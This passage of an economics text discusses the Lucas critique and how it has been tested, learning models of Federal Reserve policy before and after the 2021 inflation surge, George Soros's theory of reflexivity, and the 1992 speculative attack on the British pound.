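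Raising the rate to 8.95 percent over the next few months, by contrast, would have been modest, with no η larger than 1.5 in absolute value. Even so, the chance of a recession in 1991 was 53 percent in the model if the Fed tightened this way, and 27 percent on the path it actually took. The chance that inflation would stay below 5.5 percent in both 1992 and 1993 was 57 percent with tightening and 36 percent without. A policymaker who fully accepted Lucas's critique could still reasonably use these numbers to weigh a recession against inflation.

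The Fed raised its rate by a full percentage point between January and May 1994, and every η was below 0.6 in absolute value. People would have expected much of the rise in those conditions.

A forecast can be poor even when the intervention is modest. For the path that the Fed followed in late 1990, the model's forecast included a substantial chance of inflation above 5.5 or 6 percent through 1993, but inflation fell to 3 percent by 1992. The statistic covers only one source of error, a missed change in what people believe about policy.

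A central bank also can't assume that a series of decisions is safe just because each one passes the test on its own. Every month of the small, persistent intervention would have passed, so the adviser has to test the entire path.

### Does the critique matter in practice?

Most economists accept the logic of the critique, but empirical evidence for it has been surprisingly hard to find. Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in them for the critique. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the literature, concluded that the apparent support vanished once models with questionable specifications were discounted.

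The usual test of the Lucas critique is to estimate an equation that leaves out expectations, find a date when policy changed, and check whether the coefficients changed too. Many studies find that the Federal Reserve began to respond much more strongly to inflation around 1980, so that is an obvious date to use. But the tests typically find no significant break. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) lists *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 2003) among the studies suggesting that the critique is unimportant in practice.

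The coefficients may have changed too little for anyone to notice, which is the explanation in Rudebusch's *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002). The paper simulates economies in which people look ahead, so the critique holds by construction. One coefficient in the simple model is the share of this period's output gap (the difference between actual and normal output) that carries over into the next. If people's decisions depend overwhelmingly on the future, Rudebusch's formulas put this share at about 0.65 when policy responds weakly to inflation and output, and at 0.37 when it responds strongly. If people look ahead only moderately, which he considers closer to the evidence, the same change in policy lowers the share only from about 0.92 to 0.88. That difference would be hard to detect in a few decades of noisy data, and ignoring it would make forecasts only slightly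 worse.

Alternatively, the coefficients may have changed considerably without the tests detecting it. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, also simulated an economy. The critique was quantitatively important in that economy, but a standard test applied to samples of realistic length could not detect it. Rudebusch objects that Lindé used a type of model that matches the real economy's dynamics poorly, described policy in terms of the money supply, and tested simple equations that few economists still used. These objections are good reasons to doubt that the critique is as important in reality as in Lindé's model, but they don't show that the test is reliable.

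Lubik and Surico found a more specific fault in the common tests, which assume that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after a change in policy. But such a change can alter the size of the errors as well as the coefficients, and the American economy did become much less volatile in the 1980s. When they allowed for this, they found breaks in both simulated data and the actual American record. Their main simulation involves a drastic change, from a policy that responds so weakly to inflation that more than one set of expectations can be self-fulfilling, to a policy under which only one set can be.

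These findings can be reconciled. Simple equations can keep working through the small, often short-lived policy changes that central banks usually make, and only a large, lasting change makes them visibly fail. Leeper and Zha found that the effects of policy surprises in their own model were stable across the decades, and they inferred that American policy had either stayed the same since 1959 or changed too little to detect statistically. Such stability is reassuring about policies similar to past ones, but it is very weak evidence about untried policies, which were the subject of the Lucas critique.

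### Working out the effects of an untried rule

The standard response to Lucas was to build models from preferences and technology, which supposedly don't change with policy, and to simulate new policies in those models. The results are only as reliable as the model. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) offers a way to do without most of the model, using occasions when a central bank surprised people by departing from its usual rule.

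Suppose, with invented numbers, that oil becomes more expensive. The central bank raises interest rates by 1 point for a year, as it usually does, and inflation rises by 2 points. On another occasion, the bank surprises everyone by announcing the same 1-point rise for a year without any such reason, and inflation falls by half a point. Subtracting the second episode from the first gives what the oil shock would have done if the bank had not reacted, which is to raise inflation by 2.5 points with interest rates unchanged.

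The same data can answer questions about a new rule. Suppose the bank had raised rates by exactly as much as inflation rose. If s is the size of the surprise that has to be added to the usual response, then

1 + s = 2 − ½s

so s = ⅔, and both interest rates and inflation rise by about 1.7 points. Nobody has to know the equations that describe households and firms, or even the bank's old rule.

This escapes the critique because McKay and Wolf assume that households and firms care about the path of interest rates they expect, but not about why they expect it. If a surprise announcement produces the same expected path as a new rule would, people behave in the same way. An older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha imposed the new rule through a fresh surprise in every period. Interest rates then followed the new rule, but people kept expecting the bank to return to its old rule, so they did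 not behave as they would have under a rule they understood. McKay and Wolf put all the surprises at the beginning, including news about later interest rates, so that people expect the whole path from the start.

An exact answer requires a separate surprise for every future period, but economists have identified only a few kinds. McKay and Wolf used two, one that changes interest rates briefly and one that changes them more gradually, and chose the combination that came closest to the rule they wanted. They applied this method to a disturbance that affects the cost of investment goods. It approximated several alternative rules well, including a standard formula that sets interest rates from inflation and output. It did not work well for a rule that keeps interest rates constant, since rates still fell considerably even in the best approximation.

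The method works only if central banks sometimes depart from their own rules, because a bank that always did what people expected would leave no surprises to study. The same problem arises with the pollster who publishes 57.1 percent at every election.

The method also rests on two substantial assumptions. The first is that effects are linear, so a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. The second is that people respond only to the expected path of policy, which rules out models where they try to infer something hidden from what they observe. Lucas's own explanation of the Phillips curve is such a model, because the baker's response to a higher price depends on how erratic she thinks policy is. McKay and Wolf consider their method suitable for comparing ways of steadying the economy around a given average, but much less so for changes in the average itself, such as a new inflation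 target. The government in the example changed the average when it moved permanently from 2 percent inflation to 6 percent.

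## The Federal Reserve after it brought inflation under control

American consumer prices rose 13.5 percent in 1980. The Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, had begun raising interest rates sharply in 1979. Two recessions followed, and by 1983 inflation had fallen to about 3 percent. It stayed fairly low until 2021.

After the Fed brought inflation under control, its forecast errors shrank, as did everyone else's. But forecasters also lost most of their advantage over people who guessed that next year's inflation would be like last year's. The Fed's long success also left little evidence of what would happen if it responded less.

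### Control removes what forecasters can foresee

Suppose that the gap between inflation and its target is

y = 2s + x + e

where s is a disturbance that everybody can see coming, such as dearer oil, x is the central bank's action, and e is a disturbance that nobody can foresee. Let s and e be independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1.

If the bank does nothing, the variance of y is 4 + 1 = 5. An expert who watches s will forecast 2s and miss only by e, so she can predict 80 percent of the variance. If the bank instead sets x = −2s, it cancels the visible disturbance exactly. Only e is left, so the variance falls to 1 and nobody can predict any of it. The expert's errors are the same size as before, but anyone who always guesses zero now does just as well.

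| Bank's action | What is left | Variance | Share an expert can foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2s + e | 5 | 80% |
| x = −s | s + e | 2 | 50% |
| x = −2s | e | 1 | 0% |
| x = −3s | −s + e | 2 | 50% |

In the last row, the bank overreacts, and inflation becomes partly predictable again. Predictable movements in inflation are therefore often a sign of imperfect control. If the Fed's staff could tell that inflation would be a point too high in two years, the Fed could usually raise interest rates now and prevent it. (It may choose not to, because it also cares about unemployment and dislikes abrupt changes in rates.)

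When the bank controls inflation well, it also becomes harder to tell what affects inflation. When x = −2s, inflation has no correlation with the oil price or with the bank's action, so an economist with only these data might conclude that neither has any effect. Similarly, a good thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees however cold it is outside and however much fuel the boiler burns, so someone who studied only the records could decide that the boiler was a waste of fuel.

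### Smaller errors and a smaller advantage

In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) compared several ways of forecasting American inflation over the coming year, using only data from before each forecast's date. One was a naive rule that repeats the past year's inflation rate, another was an equation based on past inflation alone, and a third added unemployment, as in the Phillips curve. The table converts their results into typical errors (root mean squared errors) in percentage points.

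| Forecast | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: same as the past year | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Past inflation only | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Past inflation and unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 |

All three errors fell by more than half, so inflation became much easier to predict in absolute terms, but the ranking reversed. Phillips curve forecasts had errors about 9 percent smaller than the naive rule's before 1984 and about 29 percent larger afterwards. Other measures of economic activity did no better. In the first period, two-year-ahead forecasts based on the share of factory capacity in use had a mean squared error 45 percent lower than that of the equation with past inflation alone. In the second period, it was 52 percent higher. These comparisons are imprecise because a few decades contain few independent two-year periods.

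To explain the change, Stock and Watson describe inflation as a trend plus temporary noise. The trend moves by a random amount each quarter and does not tend to move back. It typically moved by about 0.5 percentage points a quarter from the mid-1950s to about 1970, nearly 1.5 from then until 1983, and less than 0.2 after 1990, while the size of the noise hardly changed. In the 1970s, a forecaster who saw inflation come in a point higher than she expected should have raised her next forecast by about 0.75 points. After 1984, she should have raised it by only about 0.35. One would expect roughly this pattern from a competent central bank, because interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect on inflation. The bank can therefore offset lasting disturbances but not ones that vanish within a quarter.

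The decline extended to forecasts of economic activity and to forecasters who did not depend on equations. *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* (D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico, 2005) applied three popular statistical methods to 131 monthly data series and examined forecasts by the Fed's own staff and a panel of private professionals. After the mid-1980s, their advantage over naive forecasts of inflation and economic activity fell markedly for most methods and horizons. The staff and the professionals could have dropped any equation that stopped working, so outdated equations can't be the whole explanation.

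In a later version of the paper, Giannone and colleagues linked inflation's loss of predictability to measures of real activity, especially housing, that had stopped being useful predictors. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had stopped predicting economic activity. Stock and Watson mention a study by Arturo Estrella that found this gap had also stopped predicting inflation and attributed the failure to changes in the Fed's policy.

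### Better policy or good luck?

The economy may have become calmer on its own. In the worked example, a bank that sets x = −1.5s leaves half of s in the outcome. The variance is then 1.25, and an expert can foresee 20 percent of it. Both figures are the same if the bank does nothing and the visible disturbances shrink to a quarter of their usual size, so nobody could distinguish the two situations using only the record of inflation.

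Data on economic disturbances would help distinguish better policy from luck. Better policy should make inflation less sensitive to disturbances such as oil price changes without making them smaller, whereas luck should mean smaller disturbances with the same effect as before. Stock and Watson found some evidence of both. Economic activity became less variable after the mid-1980s, which alone would have made it less useful for forecasting inflation, and the coefficients in the equations changed too. They could not determine how much of that change was in the coefficients on activity and how much was in those on past inflation. They called a change in monetary policy the obvious explanation for the calmer inflation trend, but cautioned that it might not be the right one.

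In *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (2002), Stock and Watson had already tried to explain why economic growth had also become steadier. They attributed 20 to 30 percent of the decline in volatility to better policy, another 20 to 30 percent to identifiable good luck in productivity and commodity prices, and the remaining 40 to 60 percent to unknown forms of good luck. This last share was what the other explanations left over, and it appeared in their models as smaller random errors. Lubik and Surico pointed out that a change in policy can alter the size of those errors, so some of this share may also be due to policy.

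The simple version of the control story doesn't explain why the lowest error in the table above fell from 1.77 to 0.58. In the worked example, control never reduces the expert's errors, because she could already foresee everything that the bank cancels. The fall could be due to luck or to faster policy. If a disturbance that the forecaster didn't foresee arrives a month after she publishes, the Fed may still have time to offset part of it before the year ends.

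Statistical studies that tried to separate luck from policy reached conflicting results. Sargent, a leading researcher on how governments learn from data, reviewed some of them in 2002. One group found that the size of economic shocks had changed since the Second World War but that the Fed's behaviour had not. *Drifts and Volatilities*, a lecture from QuantEcon, an open teaching project that Sargent co-founded, describes a model in which the whole economy could switch between several regimes. In the best-fitting version of the model, only the shocks and the Fed's rule changed, and the rule changed too little to account for the rise and fall of inflation. These studies also face the thermostat problem. If the Fed had been cancelling disturbances successfully, the data would contain rather little information about them.

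### Beliefs that fit their own data

A controller with a wrong model may never discover the mistake. Suppose the bank in the worked example thinks that each unit of s moves inflation by 4 and each unit of its own action moves it by 2, both twice the true values. It will still set x = −2s, inflation will still equal e, and no one could forecast it better than the bank does. But the bank will believe that the variance of inflation would rise to 17 if it stopped acting, when it would actually rise to 5.

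This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a state in which an agent's model fits all the data its own policy produces, though it may be wrong about policies never tried. (Performative stability, discussed with the lending model below, is a similar idea in machine learning.) The model must also lead the agent to keep following that policy. If the bank concluded that neither s nor x affected inflation, its belief would fit the existing data perfectly, but it would have no reason to keep acting. Once it stopped, the variance would rise to 5 and the bank would discover its error.

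Sargent used the idea to explain American inflation in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999). QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation* summarises the book, in which a government repeatedly re-estimates a Phillips curve. In the simplest version, the true relationship is the one from the previous section,

u = 5 − ½(π − πᵉ)

so that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. The government doesn't know about πᵉ. It fits a straight line to unemployment and inflation, then chooses the inflation rate that makes u² + π² as small as possible.

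Suppose inflation averages 2.5 percent and people expect that rate. The government can't control inflation exactly, so it comes out slightly higher or lower each year. The line through these data is u = 6.25 − ½π, where u is unemployment and π is inflation, both in percent. A government that believes this will calculate that 2.5 percent is the best inflation rate, so it changes nothing, and the next year's data fit the line again. Once people expected zero inflation, unemployment would be 5 percent, the same as it is now, so the government gains nothing by accepting 2.5 percent inflation. It does so because it thinks that zero inflation would raise unemployment to 6.25 percent.

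The government can escape by accident. Sargent assumed that it gives recent data more weight than old data, in case the economy has changed. Its estimates therefore never settle completely, and an unusual run of shocks can make the line look flatter than it is. Suppose the estimated slope falls from 0.5 to 0.4, making the line u = 6 − 0.4π. Lowering inflation now seems to raise unemployment less, so the government aims for about 2.1 percent inflation. People see this and expect 2.1, so unemployment stays at 5 instead of rising to nearly 5.2 as the line implied. The new data make the estimated line even flatter. With a slope of 0.2 the government would aim for about 1 percent inflation, and with a slope of zero it would aim for none.

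In *Escaping Nash Inflation* (2002), In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Sargent worked out the mathematics of these escapes. One set of equations describes how the data ordinarily draw the government's beliefs back towards the self-confirming equilibrium, and another describes the most likely route out. Chance determines when an escape starts, but once it does, beliefs nearly always take the same route, and inflation falls quickly to near zero. The government then wrongly believes that even surprise inflation has no effect on unemployment. It gradually learns otherwise from small accidental surprises and is tempted to raise inflation again, so inflation drifts back up over many years.

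On this account, Volcker's disinflation could have happened without anyone at the Fed accepting the theories of Friedman, Phelps and Lucas. The data of the 1970s could have been enough to change the Fed's wrong model in a useful direction. But the fact that a simple model can produce a sudden fall in inflation is weak evidence about why this one happened. Policymakers might also have read the theories and been persuaded by them.

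### The artificial Fed of Sargent and Williams

American inflation surged in early 2021 and reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. Menon notes in a study of inflation expectations that the surge surprised both policymakers and the private sector. The Fed kept its main interest rate near zero until March 2022. According to Reis (2025), prices rose 10 percentage points more between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024 than the Fed's target implied.

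In *Rationalizing Fed Interest Rate Decisions in the 2020s* (2025), Sargent and Williams argue that the Fed was slow because of what it had learned from decades of low inflation. They built an artificial Fed that estimates a Phillips curve each quarter and then calculates the best interest rate. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest*, a lecture based on the paper, reproduces the main calculations from public data. The artificial Fed believes that

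π_t = α_t + ρ_t π_{t−1} + κ_t z_t + ε_t

where π is inflation and z is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy is producing more than its normal level. The persistence ρ is how much of last quarter's inflation carries over into this one, the slope κ is how strongly inflation responds to the gap, and ε is a random error. All three coefficients can drift. After each quarter, the Fed updates them by the rule

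θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ R_t⁻¹ X_t (π_t − X_t′θ_t)

θ is the list of coefficients (α, ρ, κ), X is the list of things they multiply (1, last quarter's inflation, the gap), and the bracket is the latest forecast error. R measures how much the variables in X usually vary and move together, so that the correction goes to the right coefficients. The gain γ, which is 0.03 in the lecture, sets how fast the Fed learns and forgets. At that value, an observation loses half its weight in about six years.

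The Fed then chooses the interest rate i that minimises the expected total, over all future quarters, of

(π − 2)² + 0.2z² + 0.5(change in i)²

with later quarters counting for somewhat less. It dislikes inflation away from 2 percent, an economy away from its normal level, and sudden changes in interest rates. It treats its current estimates as permanent, even though it revises them every quarter.

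The estimated persistence of inflation is close to 1 in the 1970s and 1980s, then falls, and is lowest after 2008. The estimated slope of the Phillips curve drifts towards zero during the 2010s. Real policymakers had similar beliefs. Janet Yellen, a former Fed chair, said in 2019 that the slope had diminished very significantly since the 1960s and that inflation had become much less persistent.

Both beliefs are reasons to wait. If inflation is 3 points too high and half of the excess disappears each quarter, only 0.2 points will be left after a year, before higher interest rates could do much. If just 5 percent disappears each quarter, 2.4 points will be left. A flat slope also means the Fed would have to cause a deep recession to lower inflation by much. The paper adds that official estimates at the time overstated how much spare capacity the economy had. The lecture leaves out this factor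 because it uses revised data.

With these beliefs, the artificial Fed hardly raises its recommended interest rate in 2021 and starts to tighten in 2022, much like the real one. The lecture then repeats the calculation with beliefs frozen at their values for early 2000, when inflation still seemed persistent and the slope seemed steeper. A Fed with those beliefs would have wanted an interest rate well above 4 percent before the real Fed had begun raising rates. The artificial Fed's goals are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from its beliefs.

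The fit is less impressive than it looks, though. The recommended and actual rates have a correlation of about 0.95 from 1991 to 2025, but the calculation starts each quarter from the previous quarter's actual rate and penalises moving away from it, so any reasonable recommendation would usually stay close to the actual rate. The model also stops learning in 2020 and 2021, because the pandemic data were so extreme that they would have distorted its estimates. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the artificial Fed could not have detected in 2021 that inflation was becoming persistent, however clear the signs were. Its shift in 2022 comes just when the researchers let it learn again.

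Similarly, the counterfactual can show that a Fed with the beliefs of 2000 would have wanted to act earlier, but not how much inflation this would have prevented. This is because it applies a different decision rule, one quarter at a time, to the inflation that actually happened.

### When success makes inflation look harmless

The Fed's beliefs may have been accurate descriptions of the data and still been bad guides to action. Sargent and Williams suggest that inflation faded quickly after the 1980s because the Fed reacted to it so strongly. To show how this could happen, they use a standard model in which households and firms look ahead. The central bank raises its interest rate by φ points for each point of inflation. The persistence that an economist would measure in the resulting data, λ, is the solution between 0 and 1 of

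βλ³ − (1 + β + κσ)λ² + (1 + h + κσφ)λ − h = 0

where β and h are the weights of expected and past inflation in firms' pricing, κ is the true slope of the Phillips curve, and σ is how strongly spending responds to interest rates. Sargent and Williams prove that λ falls as φ rises, provided that policy is strong enough to rule out self-fulfilling inflation. The lecture's illustrative values (β = 0.99, h = 0.5, κ = 0.1, σ = 1) give these results:

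| Rate rise per point of inflation (φ) | Measured persistence (λ) | Inflation left four quarters after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.97 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 52% |
| 1.9 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 3.0 | 0.50 | 6% |

The economy and its shocks are identical in every row. Inflation fades quickly in the last row, but an economist would be wrong to conclude from this that the bank can relax.

Strong policy can also make the Phillips curve look flatter than it is, though Sargent and Williams prove this only under narrower conditions. When demand threatens to push up both output and prices, a vigilant central bank prevents most of the rise, so those episodes barely appear in the data. When a supply shock raises prices, the bank raises interest rates and output falls, so high inflation coincides with a weak economy. Together, these effects hide the tendency of a strong economy to raise inflation.

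In 2019, a commentary on the blog Money and Banking relayed a warning from a group of economists that the flattening might be a direct consequence of the Fed's success. It added that the data from 1984 to 2016 contained no long period of very low unemployment, so they could not show whether such a period would cause unusually high inflation. This is a loss of counterfactual predictability, which accurate forecasts in ordinary years did not reveal. Economists later found that models estimated on data that included the turbulent 1970s predicted the post-pandemic surge in inflation better than models estimated only on the calm years from 1985 to 2019.

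*The Lost Conquest* calls the Fed's beliefs a self-confirming equilibrium, but the label doesn't quite fit. In such an equilibrium, beliefs support the policy that produces them. Here, strong policy leads the Fed to believe that inflation is harmless, much as the bank concluded that neither s nor x mattered, and that belief leads the Fed to weaken its policy. A cycle is more likely, in which the Fed becomes complacent after succeeding, inflation returns, and the Fed relearns its lesson. The cycle could be very slow, because a Fed that had become too relaxed would look much like a vigilant one until a large shock arrived.

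*Inflation Persistence as an Outcome of Monetary Policy* (Doh and Vasiljevic, 2026) describes evidence that investors came to expect a weaker policy response to inflation. In 2017–2019, when bond investors expected an extra point of inflation, they also expected interest rates to be 1.9 points higher. In 2020–2022, they expected rates to be only 1.1 points higher. If those were the values of φ in the model above, the share of inflation left after a year would rise from 25 to 90 percent. The comparison is rough because the market measure isn't exactly φ and the model's other numbers are only illustrative, but it suggests that the Fed's influence over persistence could be large. The market measure rose again after the Fed tightened policy.

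The Fed could have tested its beliefs by deliberately varying its policy, but this would have made inflation less stable. Suppose the bank in the worked example adds a random amount to x each quarter to measure the effect of its own action, whose true value is 1. If the random amounts have a standard deviation of 0.1, they raise the variance of inflation by only 1 percent, but the bank would need about 10,000 quarters to reduce the standard error of its estimate to 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would need only 400 quarters, or a century, but the variance would be 25 percent higher throughout. The added variance, summed over all the quarters, is the same in both cases, and few central bankers would be willing to defend either experiment publicly.

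### Other explanations for 2021

The Fed may have been slow because its goals had changed. In August 2020 it announced that it would aim for inflation that averaged 2 percent over time, rather than 2 percent regardless of past inflation. If inflation has been 1.5 percent for three years and then jumps to 4, the four-year average is still only about 2.1, so a central bank that targets the average has little reason to act. *Did the Fed Do What It Said?* (Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the Fed set interest rates before and after the announcement. The Fed responded to current inflation before 2020, but afterwards it seems to have responded strongly to average inflation instead, as it had promised.

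This challenges the artificial Fed, whose goals stay the same throughout. Inflation has surged only once since 2020, so it is hard to tell a change in goals from a change in beliefs. The two may also be connected. If a central bank thinks that inflation fades quickly and that it responds little to a strong economy, it has less to fear from promising to let inflation run above target for a while. The years of low inflation were one of the reasons for the new strategy.

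The supply-shock explanation is different because it mainly concerns why inflation rose. In the conventional account that Reis sets out, consumers rushed to spend their pandemic savings and government support while the supply of workers and goods was still recovering. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023) emphasise that spending on goods recovered faster than spending on services, which made it reasonable to expect the pressure on prices to be temporary and made it take longer to realise that the labour market was tight. Goods inflation fell rapidly after mid-2022, as Doh and Vasiljevic show, but overall inflation fell much more slowly. The Fed was therefore partly right about the original shock. Its mistake, on their account, was to treat the persistence of inflation as depending only on the shock, when it also depended on the Fed's response.

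Sargent and Williams also acknowledge a fiscal explanation. According to the fiscal theory of the price level, prices adjust until the real value of government debt matches the future budget surpluses that people expect. If a government owes $100 and people expect surpluses worth only $90, they try to spend the difference, and prices rise by about 11 percent, cutting the real value of the debt to $90. American pandemic relief was very large and came with no plan to repay it, so the theory predicts a burst of inflation much like the one that occurred. In some versions of the theory, higher interest rates can lower inflation now only by raising it later. If those versions are right, a Fed with the beliefs of 2000 would have spread the same inflation over more years, so the actual Fed's complacency mattered much less.

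The Fed's past success may also have made its delay less harmful. Emi Nakamura, an economist at Berkeley, argued at a Fed conference in 2025 that measures of inflation expectations during the surge showed a broad belief that prices would cool. Bond markets tightened financial conditions well before the Fed raised rates, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. This is compatible with the weaker response that Doh and Vasiljevic describe, because investors who expect rates to rise by 1.1 points for each point of inflation still expect rates to rise slightly more than inflation. The reputation that the Fed had earned since Volcker therefore helped tighten financial conditions in 2021 before the Fed acted, even if the same record had encouraged it to wait.

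Blinder (2024), a former vice chair of the Fed, considers whether a central bank that forecasts poorly should stop acting on forecasts and wait until inflation appears. He calls this the "Bunker Hill" strategy, after the order not to fire until soldiers could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. In the early 2020s, he writes, the Fed faced supply shocks with "only a dim memory of a reliable Phillips curve". The traditional objection to waiting is that interest rates take effect slowly, so the bank would always be late. Another objection comes from the worked example, where oil prices are useless for forecasting inflation when x = −2s, but only because the bank is responding to them. If the bank ignored them because of their poor forecasting record, the variance of inflation would rise from 1 back to 5.

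## Traders large enough to move their own market

Unlike a central bank, which usually wants people to know what it will do next, a large trader usually wants to hide her plans, because anyone who knows what she is about to buy can buy it first. But both have to forecast prices that their own actions will change. The investor George Soros built a theory around this problem, and in 1992 his fund bet billions of dollars that the British pound would fall.

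### Soros's reflexivity

Soros studied under the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never be certain that a theory is true. Soros first published his own theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* in 1987. He reduces it to two propositions in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014). The first, fallibility, is that participants in a situation always have a biased or inconsistent view of it. The second, reflexivity, is that they act on this view and so change the situation.

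Thinking therefore has two functions. The cognitive function is to understand the world, so the facts shape people's beliefs. People also try to change the world, and through this manipulative function their beliefs shape the facts. *The Theory of Reflexivity* (Soros, 2004) uses the milder term "participating function" for the second. Saying "it is raining" doesn't affect the weather, but saying "I love you" can change both people's feelings, and therefore whether the statement is true.

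Share prices can change the companies they are supposed to value. Suppose a company has 10 million shares and earns $10 million a year, or $1 a share. It wants to raise $100 million for a factory that will earn another $10 million a year. If its shares sell for $10, it must issue 10 million new shares, and earnings stay at $1 a share. If optimists have pushed the price up to $20, it must issue only 5 million, and earnings rise to $1.33 a share. The factory is the same in both cases, so the growth the optimists expected happens only because they pushed up the price.

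Soros thinks every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of a house doesn't depend on how easily people can borrow. Cheap loans raise house prices, higher prices reduce defaults, and fewer defaults encourage banks to lend more. Eventually expectations get so far from reality that people notice, though many carry on for a while. Then the process reverses, usually much faster, because lenders force borrowers to sell. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when banks judged countries such as Brazil by their debt ratios, which the banks' own lending had improved.

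In what Soros calls positive feedback, beliefs and reality drive each other further apart. Negative feedback brings them closer together and may lead to the equilibrium of economics textbooks, which he regards as an extreme case.

### Is the theory vague, or old?

Beliefs and facts can depend on each other without making the outcome uncertain. Soros argues otherwise, on the grounds that neither then has an independent variable to determine it. But potato prices and growers' expectations depend on each other, and rational growers still expect exactly $8. A self-reinforcing belief also doesn't always move further and further from reality. In the election example, the bandwagon effect stopped at 57.1 percent. Soros's verbal account doesn't specify how strongly beliefs and facts affect each other, so we can't tell from it whether the process settles down.

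The economist Robert Solow accused Soros of misunderstanding basic technical terms. The New York Review of Books agreed that Solow had a point, but suspected that Soros had offended economists mainly by challenging them in their own field.

Another objection is that little in the theory is new. *Reflexivity unpacked* breaks it down into performativity, self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty, which other researchers had already analysed well. Soros names Merton, Popper and Keynes as predecessors. He accepts that he is stating the obvious, "but only up to a point", because he thinks economists had ignored it.

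Muth's and Lucas's models do address how beliefs affect outcomes, but they assume that people's beliefs are right on average. The baker in Lucas's model doesn't know why the price of bread rose, but she knows exactly how often each cause occurs. In *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, Frydman and Goldberg (2013) argue that economists' models leave out a deeper kind of fallibility, in which people don't know the probabilities. This is the best argument for Soros's theory, but it also makes the theory hard to test. Soros admits that his model of boom and bust does not give dates and that negative feedback can stop a boom at any stage, so almost any price chart is compatible with the model.

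Soros replies that the theory has helped him make money. He compares his own expectations with market prices, bets on the difference, and reconsiders if the price moves against him. His record shows that he is a very good investor, but it is weaker evidence for the theory, because he might have done as well without it. A large investor can also profit by making his own forecasts come true, and some people think Soros did so in 1992.

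### The attack on the pound

As a member of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), Britain had promised to keep the pound within a narrow range against the German mark. If the pound fell to the bottom of that range, the Bank of England could buy pounds with its foreign currency reserves, or raise interest rates to make pounds more attractive to hold. Years before Britain joined, Treasury officials had warned that buying pounds under pressure "would be of very limited use", according to OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023). Raising interest rates would be painful, because Britain was in recession and many homeowners had floating-rate mortgages. Germany was keeping its rates high to restrain the boom that followed reunification.

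Johnson, in *On Working with George Soros, and Breaking the British Pound*, describes how Soros's team assessed the bet. If Britain devalued, they would gain 18 to 20 percent. If it didn't, the pound would stay within its range, and they would lose about 1.25 percent. A bet with a gain of 18 and a loss of 1.25 is profitable on average if the chance of winning, q, satisfies

18q > 1.25(1 − q)

which means that q only has to be above 6.5 percent. Soros could therefore sensibly bet on a devaluation that he thought unlikely, and by betting he would make it more likely.

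Accounts differ on the size of the bet. Jaffe and Machan (1992) reported in *How the market overwhelmed the central banks* that Soros had borrowed and sold about $7 billion in pounds, with $1 billion in collateral for this and several related bets. Boss Hunting, a lifestyle site, quotes him as saying that the position was worth almost $10 billion and that he had planned to sell more. Johnson recalls a decision to start at $15 billion, when Britain had about $22 billion in reserves.

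On the evening of 15 September 1992, news agencies carried remarks by Helmut Schlesinger, the president of Germany's central bank. Italy had just devalued its currency, and Schlesinger suggested that a broader realignment would have worked better. Soros took this as a signal for everyone to sell sterling.

Naef (2022), in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, used the Bank of England's archives to reconstruct the next day, now known as Black Wednesday. The Bank had spent more than £1 billion by 9 a.m. At 11 a.m. the government raised its interest rate from 10 to 12 percent, and at 2.15 p.m. it announced a further rise to 15 percent. The Bank spent more than $22 billion in a few hours, but the pound stayed at its floor. That evening the government announced that Britain was leaving the ERM and cancelled the second rise before it took effect.

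The rate rises were unlikely to work unless traders expected them to last. Raising an annual rate from 10 to 15 percent adds only about 0.1 percent to the cost of borrowing pounds for a week, which is trivial to someone who expects the pound to fall by 10 percent or more. Traders also knew that the government had delayed the first rise for fear of hurting homeowners. The Bank cut rates by a percentage point soon after the pound was free to fall (Bank of England, *Operation of monetary policy*, 1992).

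The pound dropped about 10 percent, and Soros and his clients made some $1.5 billion from that month's turmoil across Europe. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) put Britain's loss at £3.3 billion.

### Did Soros cause what he predicted?

Jaffe and Machan thought that Soros was betting on the inevitable. By 1992 nearly everyone could see that the pound was overvalued, and many others were selling it, including American banks and companies protecting their profits. Soros's sales of $7 billion to $10 billion were equal to between a third and a half of what the Bank of England bought on Black Wednesday, but he had sold some of his pounds earlier, so his share of that day's sales was smaller.

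Naef doubts that the crisis was inevitable. He combined changes in exchange rates, interest rates and central bank purchases into an index of pressure on each currency. The pound showed little strain until Schlesinger's remarks, but the next day its index was 35 standard deviations above the average. In a statistical forecast without the remarks, the pound remained under considerable pressure, but far less than it actually faced. The index doesn't measure how many traders are waiting for a reason to sell, though, so it might have been low even if a crisis was bound to come. The Independent also reports that the Bank had sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency over the preceding months, which suggests that the pound was already under strain.

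France survived a larger attack. Its central bank spent $35 billion of reserves defending the franc between 17 and 25 September, bought them all back over the next 23 trading days, and made a small profit. But France had more help from Germany and a government more committed to the ERM, and few people thought the franc was overvalued. Its survival shows that heavy selling doesn't always succeed, but it doesn't show that the pound could have survived.

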